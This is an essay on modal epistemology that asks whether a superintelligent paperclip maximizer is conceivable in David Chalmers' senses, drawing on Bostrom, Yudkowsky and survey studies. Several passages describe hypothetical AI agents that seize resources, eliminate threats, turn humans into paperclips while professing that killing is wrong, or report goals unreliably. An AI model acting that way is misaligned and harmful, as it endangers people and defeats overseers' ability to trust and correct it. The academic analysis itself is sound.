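# Kinds of conceivability and the imagined superintelligent agent with arbitrary goals

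## The imagined agent and Chalmers' kinds of conceivability

A statement is conceivable, roughly, if a person can suppose or imagine it true without running into a contradiction. Peter Menzies recounts in *Possibility and Conceivability* that Descartes, Berkeley and Hume all took conceivability as the mark of the possible. Philosophers still describe a strange case in detail, find nothing absurd in it, and conclude that such a thing could exist. Nick Bostrom (2012) wrote in *The Superintelligent Will* that one can "easily conceive" of an AI with a single basic aim, such as counting the sand grains on Boracay, a Philippine island, calculating the digits of pi forever, or maximizing the number of paperclips in its future lightcone (the region of space and time that it could ever affect). Many readers reason in the same way as the philosophers and conclude that a superintelligent machine with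 such a goal is possible.

The strength of that step depends on what "conceive" means. Unrestrained imagination can include impossible things. *The Epistemology of Modality* (Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner, 2021), an encyclopedia entry on how anyone knows what is possible, gives water without hydrogen and transparent iron as examples. The philosopher David Chalmers has distinguished several meanings of "conceivable", some of which are much better evidence of possibility than others. Applying his distinctions here first requires a more exact description of Bostrom's agent.

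### Bostrom's agent

Bostrom made his remark while warning against anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human motives into things that lack them. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on old science-fiction magazine covers that show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a creature with a different evolutionary history would find her attractive. Because an alien would have evolved, one might still expect it to care about food, injury or offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. The sand-counter and the paperclip maximizer illustrate how far from human motives such a mind could be. Bostrom adds that an AI with simple goals like these would be easier to create than one with human-like values, but this is a claim about engineering that cannot be settled by what we can conceive.

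The "easily conceive" remark concerns an artificial intelligence of no particular ability. Bostrom turns to great intelligence a page or two later, when he introduces the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. A paperclip maximizer might want steel and electricity, but only because they help it make paperclips. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point stands for an agent with that intelligence and that goal.

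"More or less" allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have the memory for complex motivations. An agent may also need enough processing power to connect its decisions closely with a set of goals before those goals count as its own. And a mind that can modify itself, and that urgently wants to be stupid, might not remain intelligent for long. Bostrom thinks these qualifications should not obscure the main idea. He specifies in a footnote that he means logical possibility, which on the usual definition, given by Mallozzi and colleagues, requires only consistency with the laws of logic. The thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a goal of one's choosing.

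Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers mean more by it, and he illustrates the difference with an example from Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a hedonist who cares in the ordinary way about his pleasures and pains, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day, though when Tuesday arrives he minds the suffering as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, because the man could still be a flawless planner, and so very intelligent in the sense that matters for the thesis.

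He handles morality in the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them, an agent could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty full understanding requires. A superintelligent agent, then, is one whose instrumental reasoning far exceeds any human's, whatever its goals.

This definition gives Bostrom an argument that does not depend on his remark about conceiving. He points out that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. Route-planning software, for example, finds the shortest way to a hospital by the same method as the shortest way to a casino. How much this argument shows is debatable. The definition also explains some of the disagreement over whether the agent is conceivable. Someone who takes "intelligence" to include some grasp of what is worth doing may well find a brilliant paperclip maximizer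 hard to conceive of, but so far that person and Bostrom are considering different statements.

### The single-agent statement and the general statement

Discussions of the paperclip maximizer tend to conflate two claims. The single-agent statement is "There is a superintelligent agent whose only final goal is to maximize paperclips." The relevant questions are whether this is conceivable and whether it could be true, since nobody claims that it is true. The general statement is "For more or less any final goal, there could be a superintelligent agent that has it." This amounts to the orthogonality thesis restricted to superintelligent agents, so it leaves out the less intelligent agents, whose limited memory and processing power cause the most trouble for the thesis.

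The general statement is much harder to establish, partly because it covers so many goals. A well-imagined paperclip maximizer is one instance. Bostrom's remark supplies three, all simple enough to fit into a short phrase and all about things outside the agent's own mind. They are a poor sample from which to judge goals that concern the agent's own intelligence, such as the urgent desire to be stupid, or goals far too intricate for anyone to write down. Reflecting on paperclips also doesn't help us decide whether a superintelligent agent could have, as its only final goal, the construction of a regular nineteen-sided polygon with ruler and compass alone, a case Bostrom does not discuss. Mathematicians have proved that this construction is impossible, and the agent would presumably know the proof. Perhaps it would go on wanting the polygon and find nothing useful to do about it, or perhaps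 "pursuing" a goal stops making sense once the agent is certain that no action brings the goal any closer.

The word "could" causes a different difficulty. A person who imagines a paperclip maximizer at work is imagining a situation in which the single-agent statement is true. No such situation makes the general statement true, because that statement is about what could exist. Even a situation with many superintelligent machines, each with a different goal, would include only the goals the person thought of. Support for the general statement therefore has to come one goal at a time, or from a reason that applies to all goals at once, as Bostrom's point about search is supposed to.

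Bostrom also qualifies the thesis with "more or less". If someone finds an impossible pairing of goal and intelligence, a defender of the thesis may count it as a permitted exception, and Bostrom does not say how many exceptions would make the thesis false. This protects the general statement from refutation, but also leaves it less clear what one would have to show to establish it.

### Prima facie, secunda facie and ideal conceivability

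In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, David Chalmers treats conceivability as an epistemic notion, concerned with what thinkers can work out. Roughly, a statement is conceivable when it expresses a coherent hypothesis, one that nobody can rule out a priori, that is, by reasoning alone.

Conceivability in this sense applies to statements, not things. Strictly speaking, a paperclip maximizer is neither conceivable nor inconceivable, although a particular statement about one may be either. This matters because one mental picture can fit several statements. A picture of a robot on a mountain of paperclips fits both "There is a machine that has made a great many paperclips" and the single-agent statement, but only the single-agent statement mentions superintelligence or final goals.

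Chalmers also sets aside the everyday sense of "conceivable". In conversation, "It is conceivable that a company will build such an agent within ten years" usually means that nothing the speaker knows rules it out. He excludes this sense because philosophers want to be able to conceive of things they know to be false, such as flying pigs.

A statement is prima facie conceivable when it passes the test on a thinker's first consideration, so the result depends on the thinker. "2 + 2 = 5" fails for practically everyone. The denial of a long and difficult theorem passes for most people, who have no means of ruling it out, but fails for a mathematician who has followed the proof. Two people who disagree about whether a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is prima facie conceivable may therefore both be right, each about themselves.

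Some prima facie judgments of conceivability don't survive a minute's thought. Chalmers calls a statement secunda facie conceivable when it still seems conceivable after reasonably careful reflection. He considers this much stronger evidence of possibility than prima facie conceivability, though it can also mislead. For example, the logician Gottlob Frege accepted principles about sets that he had reflected on for a long time, and Bertrand Russell then derived a contradiction from them.

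A statement is ideally conceivable when it passes the test with a justification that no better reasoning could defeat. Menzies discusses an example from the philosopher David Lewis that shows why some such standard is needed. A person can construct a regular polygon of seventeen sides with ruler and compass, by a complicated procedure, but not one of nineteen. Yet when people imagine the two constructions, they imagine much the same thing, a tangle of arcs and lines with a polygon in the middle. The impossible construction looks as good as the possible one because nobody imagines it line by line. Menzies concludes that the vividness or clarity of the mental act doesn't distinguish the two cases, but that a geometer who tried to carry out both constructions would soon notice the difference.

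Menzies' remedy is to appeal to an "ideal conceiver", someone with none of the limitations that ordinarily lead people to discount a claim to have conceived something. These include bad reasoning, inattention and poor memory, and the list is open-ended. Menzies holds that something is possible if and only if an ideal conceiver could conceive of it. Ordinary conceiving is still a sign of possibility, but a defeasible one, just as a thing's looking red is a defeasible sign that it is red.

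Chalmers prefers to do without the ideal conceiver, since it is not obvious that such a being could exist; for every possible reasoner there may be a better one. His definition needs only the idea of one piece of reasoning defeating another, which people already use when they ask whether somebody knows something or merely believes it. He adds that "better reasoning" must not mean "reasoning that is better at detecting what is possible", because then the link between ideal conceivability and possibility would hold by definition and prove nothing.

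### Negative and positive conceivability

The grades above describe how well a statement passes a test, and the test comes in two versions. A statement is negatively conceivable when no one can rule it out a priori. In practice, people claim negative conceivability when they have looked for a contradiction and found none. Menzies' notion is close to this, since for him conceiving of something means supposing it without being able to reduce the supposition to absurdity. Chalmers adds that a statement is not negatively conceivable if reasoning alone shows that it is too vague to be definitely true. That could matter for the general statement, which includes the phrase "more or less".

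A statement is positively conceivable when someone can coherently imagine a situation in which it is true. They have a particular arrangement of things in mind and recognize it as a case in which the statement holds. They don't need a mental image, since people can imagine molecules, or Germany winning the Second World War, without picturing anything an observer could see at a glance. But they must be able to fill in any details of the situation without a contradiction appearing.

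The imagined situation must also verify the statement, in Chalmers' term, which means that reflection on the situation must show that the statement is true in it. Imagining evidence for the statement is not enough. If somebody imagines reliable witnesses testifying that a man committed a murder, the situation does not verify that he did it, because the witnesses might be mistaken.

The standard example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. Philosophers often offer it as a counterexample to arguments from conceivability in general. The conjecture and its negation both seem conceivable, but one of them must be impossible, since a mathematical falsehood could not have been true. Chalmers replies that both are conceivable only in the weakest sense, prima facie and negatively, meaning that nobody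 can currently rule out either one. Conceiving of them positively is harder. A person may imagine a famous mathematician announcing a proof to applause, but an audience could applaud a mistaken proof in the same way. The imagined scene contains evidence for the conjecture but does not verify it.

A flying pig is a far clearer case of conceivability. It is easy to picture, and if someone doubts that its wings could carry its weight, we can imagine a lighter pig or a thicker atmosphere. Adding further details seems unlikely to produce a contradiction. Chalmers judges "There is a flying pig" to be almost certainly ideally conceivable.

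| Kind of conceivability | When a statement has it | Goldbach's conjecture and its negation | "There is a flying pig" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prima facie negative | A thinker cannot rule it out a priori on first consideration | Both pass | Passes |
| Prima facie positive | A thinker imagines a situation that seems coherent and seems to verify it | Either passes only if the thinker mistakes an announcement for the truth | Passes |
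| Secunda facie positive | The positive judgment survives a reasonably searching reflection | Neither passes at present | Passes |
| Ideal negative | No reasoning, however good, would rule it out a priori | Only the true one passes, if ideal reasoning can settle the question; otherwise both | Almost certainly passes |
| Ideal positive | Someone could coherently imagine a situation that verifies it, and no better reasoning would undo that judgment | Only the true one passes, if ideal reasoning can settle the question; otherwise probably neither | Almost certainly passes |

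Positive conceivability implies negative conceivability of the same grade, because if someone can coherently imagine a situation that verifies a statement, nobody can rule the statement out a priori. The reverse fails for prima facie conceivability, as Goldbach's conjecture shows. Whether it also fails for ideal conceivability is an open question, though Chalmers argues that it does not. He concedes that negative conceivability is better defined, because he has no strict definition of imagining a situation. Positive conceivability is closer to what Descartes had in mind and to what philosophers usually rely on in thought experiments.

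Statements that are positively conceivable at first sight but turn out not to be coherent are surprisingly rare. One of the better examples is the Grim Reaper paradox. Imagine infinitely many reapers, the first of whom will kill you at 1 p.m. if you are still alive. The second will likewise do so at 12:30, the third at 12:15, and so on, ever closer to noon. You are alive just before noon, and only a reaper can kill you. Each reaper is easy to imagine, and combining them seems harmless. But you cannot survive to any moment after noon, because some reaper would already have reached you, and no reaper can kill you, because an earlier one would always have done it first. The scenario is therefore incoherent even though each part of it is coherent. Superintelligence and an exclusive devotion to paperclips are also each easy to imagine, so for Bostrom's agent we need to examine whether the two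 can be combined.

Chalmers also distinguishes primary from secondary conceivability. A statement is primarily conceivable if we can conceive that it may actually be true, and secondarily conceivable if we can conceive that it might have been true, given how the world actually is. The scheme draws on James van Cleve's 1983 distinction between strong and weak conceivability, Stephen Yablo's 1993 work tying conceiving to imagining a situation, and Menzies' 1998 account of the ideal conceiver. Chalmers first used it to argue against materialism, with the example of zombies (beings physically identical to people but without conscious experience). In *The Inconceivability Argument*, Brian Cutter argues that nobody can ideally and positively conceive of physical truths giving rise to conscious experience, and that this counts against physicalism.

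Philosophers do not appear to have applied Chalmers' whole scheme to artificial agents in print, so any verdict on the paperclip maximizer in these terms is analysis that should not be credited to Chalmers or Bostrom. Bostrom's word "easily" suggests a first impression, so he seems to be claiming only prima facie conceivability. He does not say whether he means the negative or the positive kind. If he means the negative kind, that he sees no contradiction in such an agent, a critic has to produce one. If he means the positive kind, that he can imagine a situation with the agent in it, the critic can ask him for the details.

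## Negative conceivability: finding no contradiction in the agent

On the weakest reading, Bostrom sees no contradiction in a superintelligent agent whose only final goal is to maximize paperclips. A critic could look for a contradiction in the goal itself, which might turn out to make no sense, or in the combination, since perhaps no single agent could have both that goal and that much intelligence. Superintelligence by itself seems consistent. A being that knew everything might raise puzzles, but Bostrom's agent only has to reason far better than any human.

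### Contradictions inside the goal

Yudkowsky checks whether a goal makes sense by imagining that rich aliens offer to pay for it. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a forum for AI safety research, the aliens pay a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People could estimate how many paperclips a plan would yield and look for plans that yield more, and they would still remember to harvest food in the meantime.

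Suppose the aliens would pay only if the number of apples on a table were even and odd at once. Nobody could earn the money, because the goal contradicts itself. Yudkowsky's other bad goal, to make the SHA512 hash of a digitized representation of the universe's quantum state equal 0 as often as possible, is merely intractable. SHA512 turns any data into a number of 512 binary digits, and it scrambles the data so thoroughly that the only known way to get a chosen result is to keep trying inputs, about 2^512 of them on average. Nobody would know how to earn that money either, but the universe could pass through a state whose hash is 0, so an agent could get what it wanted by luck.

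So only the apples involve a contradiction, and it lies in what the agent wants, not obviously in the wanting. Mathematicians spent centuries trying to square the circle with ruler and compass, and they certainly wanted to, though it is impossible. But they didn't know it was impossible, whereas a superintelligent agent would see the contradiction in the apples immediately. If a goal is a ranking of outcomes by how well they satisfy it, then this goal ranks all outcomes equally, since every one of them fails completely. Any action would be as good as any other, and nothing in the agent's behaviour would distinguish it from an agent that wanted nothing. As with the nineteen-sided polygon, we can ask whether it would still count as having a goal.

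A paperclip maximizer would rank an outcome with a million paperclips above one with ten, and it could affect which one comes about. The word "maximize" raises a small worry, because if the agent could always make one more paperclip, there would be no largest number to aim at. Bostrom's restriction to the agent's future lightcone may remove this worry, and otherwise we can take the goal to be that more paperclips are always better than fewer. The goal is also slightly vague, since it may be indeterminate whether a bent staple is a paperclip. But an agent devoted to ordinary steel paperclips would still be a definite case of a paperclip maximizer.

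### Contradictions between the goal and the intelligence

Reasoning about how goals and intelligence fit together has revealed more difficulties, though mostly for goals other than making paperclips. Two of Bostrom's constraints, on memory and on the processing power an agent needs for a set of goals to count as its own, are problems for unintelligent agents. A superintelligent agent has plenty of both, and wanting paperclips takes little memory.

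The memory constraint still matters for the general statement. Some goals might consist of a list of conditions too long for a given mind to store. A larger mind could store the list, but no finite mind could store a goal that has no finite description. In a purely mathematical sense, most goals have no finite description if there are infinitely many possible outcomes, because there are then more ways of ranking the outcomes than there are finite computer programs. Bostrom does not make this point, and he might reply that a ranking nobody could state is not what he means by a goal.

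His example of the mind that urgently wants to be stupid is weaker than it looks. He says only that such a mind "might not remain intelligent for very long". A superintelligent agent can have this desire at noon without contradiction. A conflict appears only if we add that the agent can change itself, has no reason to wait, and is still superintelligent a year later. An agent with a more patient version of the desire might stay superintelligent for decades while it made sure that nobody could ever repair it.

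Yudkowsky gives a more awkward case, the goal of making paperclips "for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips". ("Terminal" is his word for "final".) This goal specifies why the agent acts as well as what it brings about, and it is hard to say what an agent with such a goal would be like. He therefore limits the thesis to goals that concern results and do not specify a method of reasoning. A cruder example is an agent whose only final goal is never to plan anything. It could be superintelligent only by having great skill at planning that it never used, since any plan for avoiding planning would violate that goal.

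The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong built exceptions like these into his 2013 version of the thesis, which requires that the goals be "of feasible complexity" and not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) quotes this version.

These cases explain why the general statement has to include "more or less". A ranking of outcomes with no finite description would refute the unqualified version, "For any final goal whatever, there could be a superintelligent agent that has it", assuming that agents are finite and that such a ranking counts as a goal. The refutation would need no experiment, so the unqualified version would not even be negatively conceivable. Among all mathematically possible rankings of outcomes, the exceptions vastly outnumber the goals that an agent could have, so "more or less any" is a fair description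 only if we count just the goals that a person could write down. The known exceptions among those are few and rather contrived, and on this reading nobody seems to have derived a contradiction from the general statement.

No one has derived a contradiction from the single-agent statement either. None of the constraints above applies to paperclips, which are simple, external to the agent and possible to make. So the statement is prima facie negatively conceivable, at least for a reader who has no other kind of argument against it.

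### The size of mind design space

Some writers go beyond reporting that they have found no contradiction. They argue that there are so many possible minds that some must want paperclips. Bostrom lays the groundwork for this by comparing the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem vastly different to us but whose brains were nearly identical in design. In the space of all logically possible minds, the two would be close neighbours. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* represents everyone who has ever lived as a single tiny dot in that space, and infers that a claim about all possible AIs is much more dubious than a claim about at least one. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, equates minds with software and argues that there are infinitely many of them.

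Yudkowsky argues by counting possible minds. A million bits are enough to specify about 2^1,000,000 minds, so any claim of the form "Some mind has property P" has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true, and any claim of the form "No mind has property P" has as many chances to be false. In an earlier essay, *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), he allowed a trillion bits and concluded that for every argument, however convincing we find it, at least one possible mind would not accept it. If P is "is superintelligent and wants only paperclips", the same arithmetic seems to show that Bostrom's agent is one of these possible minds.

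The argument shows that the agent is possible only if some mind could have P. Let *p* be the fraction of the 2^1,000,000 designs that have P. If *p* is as small as 1 in 2^999,000, there are still 2^1,000 designs with P, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If *p* is zero, there are none, and allowing a trillion bits instead of a million makes no difference. A contradictory property has no instances in a space of any size. But *p* is greater than zero exactly when at least one design has P, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

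Having infinitely many candidates doesn't guarantee that one has a given property either. There are infinitely many even numbers greater than 2, and so in Yudkowsky's sense infinitely many chances for one of them to be prime, but none is. The same is true of minds, if we follow Yampolskiy and treat them as programs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Yet nothing about this ability sounds absurd, and before Turing's proof someone might well have argued that at least one of the infinitely many possible programs must have it.

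The talk of "chances" makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it suggests that each of the 2^1,000,000 designs has its own small, independent chance of combining superintelligence with a love of paperclips. If that were so, the combination would almost certainly occur somewhere. But people who doubt that such an agent is possible suspect that some general truth about intelligence and goals rules out the combination in every design. How confident we should be that the agent is possible therefore depends almost entirely on how likely we think it is that there is such a truth, and hardly at all on the number of designs.

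The same reasoning also works against the general statement, which is an existential claim about minds but a universal claim about goals. If a large space of minds gives every existential claim many chances to be true, a large space of goals gives this universal claim many chances to be false. The qualification "more or less" allows for a few counterexamples, but not for a principle that excludes a large class of goals at once.

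Yudkowsky is aware of some of this. He calls the argument "exceptionally generic", since it would apply equally well to any property of a mind, though he still considers it weighty. He recommends it for a more modest purpose, which it serves well. People tend to picture AIs as a strange foreign tribe, and to ask why an AI would pursue paperclips when it wouldn't have any fun that way. Thinking about a huge space of designs prompts the better question of whether there could be minds that do not pursue fun. Everyone we have met shares a brain plan and an evolutionary history, so the fact that no human wants only paperclips tells us very little about whether anything could. The argument answers that objection, but it cannot answer someone who claims to have found an actual incompatibility.

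*No Universally Compelling Arguments* also contains a better argument that does not rely on counting. Suppose that a certain transistor in an artificial mind outputs +3 volts when the mind has just accepted some persuasive argument. Yudkowsky points out that someone could build a nearly identical system with a trapdoor under the transistor, from which a little grey man climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. This system would not accept the argument. Because Yudkowsky describes a particular design rather than assuming that one exists, he has good grounds for saying that no argument persuades every physically possible system.

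The grey man is less help with Bostrom's agent. Altering one output shows that a system could withhold assent on one occasion, but a sceptic about the paperclip maximizer wants to know whether a system could be altered to care only about paperclips and still reason superbly about everything else. If enough little grey men interfered with its conclusions, it might no longer be intelligent. To answer the sceptic, one would have to describe the whole agent and show that it would still be intelligent.

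### Why the test is so weak

Chalmers regards prima facie negative conceivability as weak evidence of possibility when nothing else backs it up, because it means only that a person has looked for a contradiction and not found one. A contradiction may still be there, and the deeper it lies, the more likely a brief search is to miss it. Goldbach's conjecture and its negation can therefore both be prima facie negatively conceivable, even though only one of them can be true.

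Bostrom's agent leads to a similar standoff. Most people can't find a contradiction in "A superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible". They can't find one in "A superintelligent paperclip maximizer is impossible" either, since some principle that nobody has thought of might rule it out. Both claims are prima facie negatively conceivable, but they can't both be true, so this test alone gives no more reason to accept one than the other.

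Chalmers extends the warning from mathematics to any domain where we might expect deep a priori truths. It is disputable whether minds and their goals are such a domain, but Turing's theorem is a deep a priori truth about what any program can work out, and it took a proof to reveal it. Some moral realists believe there are objective moral truths that would move anyone who fully grasped them. If they are right, and if superintelligence requires such a grasp, then the single-agent statement contains a contradiction that no first inspection would reveal.

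If we find no contradiction in the idea of a flying pig, we have fairly good reason to think one is possible, because nobody expects deep a priori truths about whether a pig could fly. We know much less about what intelligence requires, so finding no contradiction in a superintelligent agent with arbitrary goals is less reassuring.

The length and quality of the search also matter. Bostrom published his thesis in 2012, Yudkowsky had been making similar claims for several years by then, and many people would have liked to refute them. No one has produced a contradiction that everybody accepts, which is better evidence than one reader's first impression. But it is still the same kind of evidence, and it is hard to say how long a search would have to go on without finding such a contradiction to be convincing.

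### What people assume at first glance

Prima facie judgments depend on who makes them, so it matters what people assume about intelligence and motives. Myers and Everett tested this in nine pre-registered studies, four of them pilots, with about 3,900 participants recruited in the United Kingdom through the online platform Prolific. In the other five studies, participants read about a hypothetical AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected it or him to be.

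In one study of 695 participants, some read that tests by experts had shown the AI or the man to be extremely intelligent, and others read that the tests had shown very low intelligence. Participants rated the intelligent agents as more moral, and the difference in intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variance in these ratings, leaving aside the other factors in the analysis. In the next study, of 739 participants, the agent began with very low intelligence and then became superhumanly intelligent, Tom through a pill and OmegaAI through an advance in machine learning. Morality ratings then rose, by 0.89 points more for the AI than for Tom on a scale from 1 to 7.

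These results might mean only that people expect a clever machine to know more about morality. That would not count against the paperclip maximizer, which could understand human morals very well and use that understanding to manipulate people. Myers and Everett therefore ran further studies in which they told participants to understand intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, which is close to Bostrom's usage. They also divided morality into moral competence (knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining judgments) and moral motivation (concern to avoid harm, help others and be fair).

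High intelligence raised ratings of both competence and motivation, but it raised competence far more. In a study of 353 people, intelligence accounted for about 50% of the variance in competence ratings and 16% in motivation ratings, leaving aside the other factors. In a study of 362 people, a breakthrough that made the agent more intelligent raised ratings of moral motivation by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for the man, Tom. When a last study asked 365 people directly what the breakthrough would change, they expected similar increases in moral motivation for the AI and Tom (0.92 and 0.89 standard deviations above "remain the same").

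| Study | Participants | What they read or rated | Effect of higher intelligence on expected morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 695 | An agent of very low or extremely high intelligence or morality | Higher, for both the AI and the man |
| 1b | 739 | An agent before and after a breakthrough in intelligence or morality | Higher, with a larger rise for the AI |
| 2a | 353 | An agent with low or high ability to achieve its goals | Higher competence and, to a lesser degree, higher motivation |
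| 2b | 362 | An agent before and after a breakthrough in that ability | Higher competence for both alike; a larger rise in motivation for the AI |
| 3 | 365 | How much the breakthrough would change the agent | Higher competence and motivation, by similar amounts for the AI and the man |

Participants in the last study expected the more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous, though the effect of intelligence on perceived danger was inconsistent across the studies.

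Many people's first reaction therefore goes somewhat against Bostrom's. He finds it easy to conceive of an AI with an utterly inhuman aim, while these participants expected an AI that became better at achieving its goals to care more about people as well. But people can expect one thing and still conceive of the alternative. Most of us expect a tall man to weigh more than a short one, yet we can easily conceive of a tall man who is very light. Myers and Everett asked what OmegaAI would probably be like, not whether a brilliant machine with no moral concern could exist. Their participants were also nearly all British, and were rating short descriptions rather than machines they had dealt with.

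As Myers and Everett point out, the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public believes. Their results are more useful as a warning about how first impressions arise. If people readily infer good motives from a machine's intelligence when they know almost nothing else about it, that habit may explain the feeling that something is wrong with a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Anyone who has that feeling should try to say what the contradiction is.

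## Positive conceivability: imagining a situation that contains the agent

A person can look for a contradiction in Bostrom's agent and find none without imagining anything in particular. Positive conceivability requires imagining a coherent situation that verifies the statement. This takes a second or two for a flying pig, but it takes some work for a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Someone who finds the agent easy to conceive of may have imagined a situation without checking whether it is coherent or what it verifies.

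Chalmers distinguishes two ways of imagining a situation. In perceptual imagination, a person forms a mental image that resembles what it would be like to see or hear it. In modal imagination, a person has in mind a situation that no image captures. For example, people can imagine an invisible being that no one can perceive. They can also imagine two different situations that would look exactly alike, such as those described by two scientific theories that predict the same observations but differ about the underlying reality.

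Supposing is easier than imagining. To suppose something is only to assume it, and we can do that with practically any statement. A geometry teacher can say "Suppose we have constructed a regular polygon of nineteen sides" and draw consequences from it without having any such construction in mind. Chalmers points out that if this counted as imagining, we could trivially imagine any statement to be true.

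Nobody can see a final goal, so a mental image of the paperclip maximizer contains machinery, coils of wire and perhaps a mountain of paperclips, but no goal. The imaginer has to supply the goal through modal imagination. The risk is that they just add the statement "This machine wants only paperclips" to the image, and so merely suppose that the machine has this goal.

### Evidence and verification

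The imagined announcement about Goldbach's conjecture was coherent, unlike the Grim Reaper story, but it contained only evidence. Under Chalmers's test for telling evidence from verification, a situation does not verify a statement if we can coherently suppose that the whole situation obtains and the statement is still false.

Adding detail to the scene would not help the announcement pass the test. The imaginer can add a second team that confirms the result and a prize committee that honours it. These additions strengthen the evidence, but the truth of the conjecture does not depend on such events. To imagine it false, for example, the imaginer would need some mathematics, such as a particular even number and a proof that no two primes add up to it.

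Goals do depend on what is in the situation, so an example about iron is a closer match. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave it in a 1998 paper, which is summarized in the blog post *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021). We imagine a scientist who accepts a Nobel Prize, thanks those who helped him create transparent iron, and holds up what looks like a sheet of glass. Imagining this gives us no reason to think that transparent iron is possible, because the same scene fits a group of scientists staging a burlesque of the ceremony or conspiring to fool the public.

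Van Inwagen thinks we know many everyday possibilities, for instance that a table could have stood two feet to the left. But he doubts that we can know whether things remote from ordinary experience, such as disembodied souls, are possible, because he thinks philosophers who imagine them never include enough detail to exclude the rival readings.

### The paperclip factory

We can imagine a planet covered with automated factories, with paperclips piled where cities used to be. A machine directs the work, gets around every obstacle, and tells any visitor that it wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. Neither Chalmers nor van Inwagen discusses this scene, but their question applies to it. Is the single-agent statement true here, or do we only have evidence for it?

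Making paperclips may be only an instrumental goal. Perhaps an engineer once asked for paperclips, and the machine wants only to please her but has badly misjudged how many she wanted. Perhaps it believes that a more powerful being is testing its obedience. In either case, the machine would drop this goal if it changed its mind about the engineer or the test.

It may also have a second final goal that has not yet made any difference. For example, it may want one particular moon in another solar system to stay as it is, but its factories have not reached that system. The single-agent statement would then be false, because paperclips would not be the agent's *only* final goal.

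Or the machine may have no goal at all. It may be playing back a long list of commands, including everything it says to visitors, that a brilliant designer worked out by predicting every obstacle. The designer's goal and intelligence would then explain the paperclips.

Much of the story usually told about the paperclip maximizer would fit an agent with a different goal equally well. Bostrom argues that an agent calculating pi, making paperclips or counting sand would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, quotes the passage. If he is right, a scene in which the machine seizes the power stations and takes the planet apart fits all three agents. Only the paperclips would distinguish the maximizer from the other two, and a patient maximizer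 might make hardly any in its first century because it was building mines.

The machine's own report is weak evidence too. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung imagines a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then turns all humans into paperclips without hesitation. Hardly anyone would conclude that it disapproved of killing, and we should be just as careful about inferring its goals from what it says about paperclips. The problem already arises with existing systems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model will readily assert one thing and then contradict it, and that if the model takes no actions, it is not obvious which assertion we should treat as its belief.

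Someone imagining the machine can rule out some rival explanations of its behavior by adding detail. If the machine reacts sensibly to events that no designer could have foreseen, it isn't playing back a list of stored responses. But whether the added details make it true that paperclips are the machine's final goal, or only more likely, depends on what it is to have a goal.

### What would make paperclips the final goal

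Many philosophers think that a goal is a state inside the agent that represents an outcome and steers the agent's planning towards it. Jerry Fodor defended a well-known version of this view, on which wanting something involves an inner symbol for it that the mind processes in the way characteristic of wanting. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein apply a similar standard to language models by asking whether the models have internal representations and dispositions to act.

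Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss a working program that contains something of this kind. Park and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville, where each character runs on a language model and text files that record its observations, plans and goals. One character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program used that goal in the character's planning, and the character went to every resident to invite them and ask what activities they would like.

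If the sentence about the party is a desire, it is one because of what the program does with it, not because someone calls it a goal. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) argues that when the designers of older programs label some states "plans" and others "goals", the states represent something to the designers, but this does not show that they represent anything to the system. So someone who imagines a person typing "Maximize paperclips" into a settings file has not yet imagined a machine with that final goal.

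On the causal-role view, the imaginer therefore has to imagine a state inside the machine that represents paperclips and directs the planning. This excludes the list of commands, which contains no such state. To exclude the wish to please the engineer, the imaginer must add that the paperclip state does not depend on another state that represents her approval. To exclude the moon, the imaginer must add that no other state plays the same role. These conditions are easy to write down, but a diagram with a box marked "goal" and an arrow to a box marked "planner" would be another caption. The imaginer also needs at least a rough idea of the process that the arrow stands for.

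Daniel Dennett, by contrast, thinks outward behaviour is enough: a system has beliefs and desires, in the fullest sense, if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider what this kind of view implies for language models, and Dung similarly uses a notion of goal on which attributing a goal means characterizing a pattern in behaviour. To avoid counting thermometers as believers, Dennett adds that the attribution must explain the system better than treating it as a mere physical object or artifact would. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the party planner meets this condition, because without the goal of a party we have little to connect its many conversations or to explain why the party took shape.

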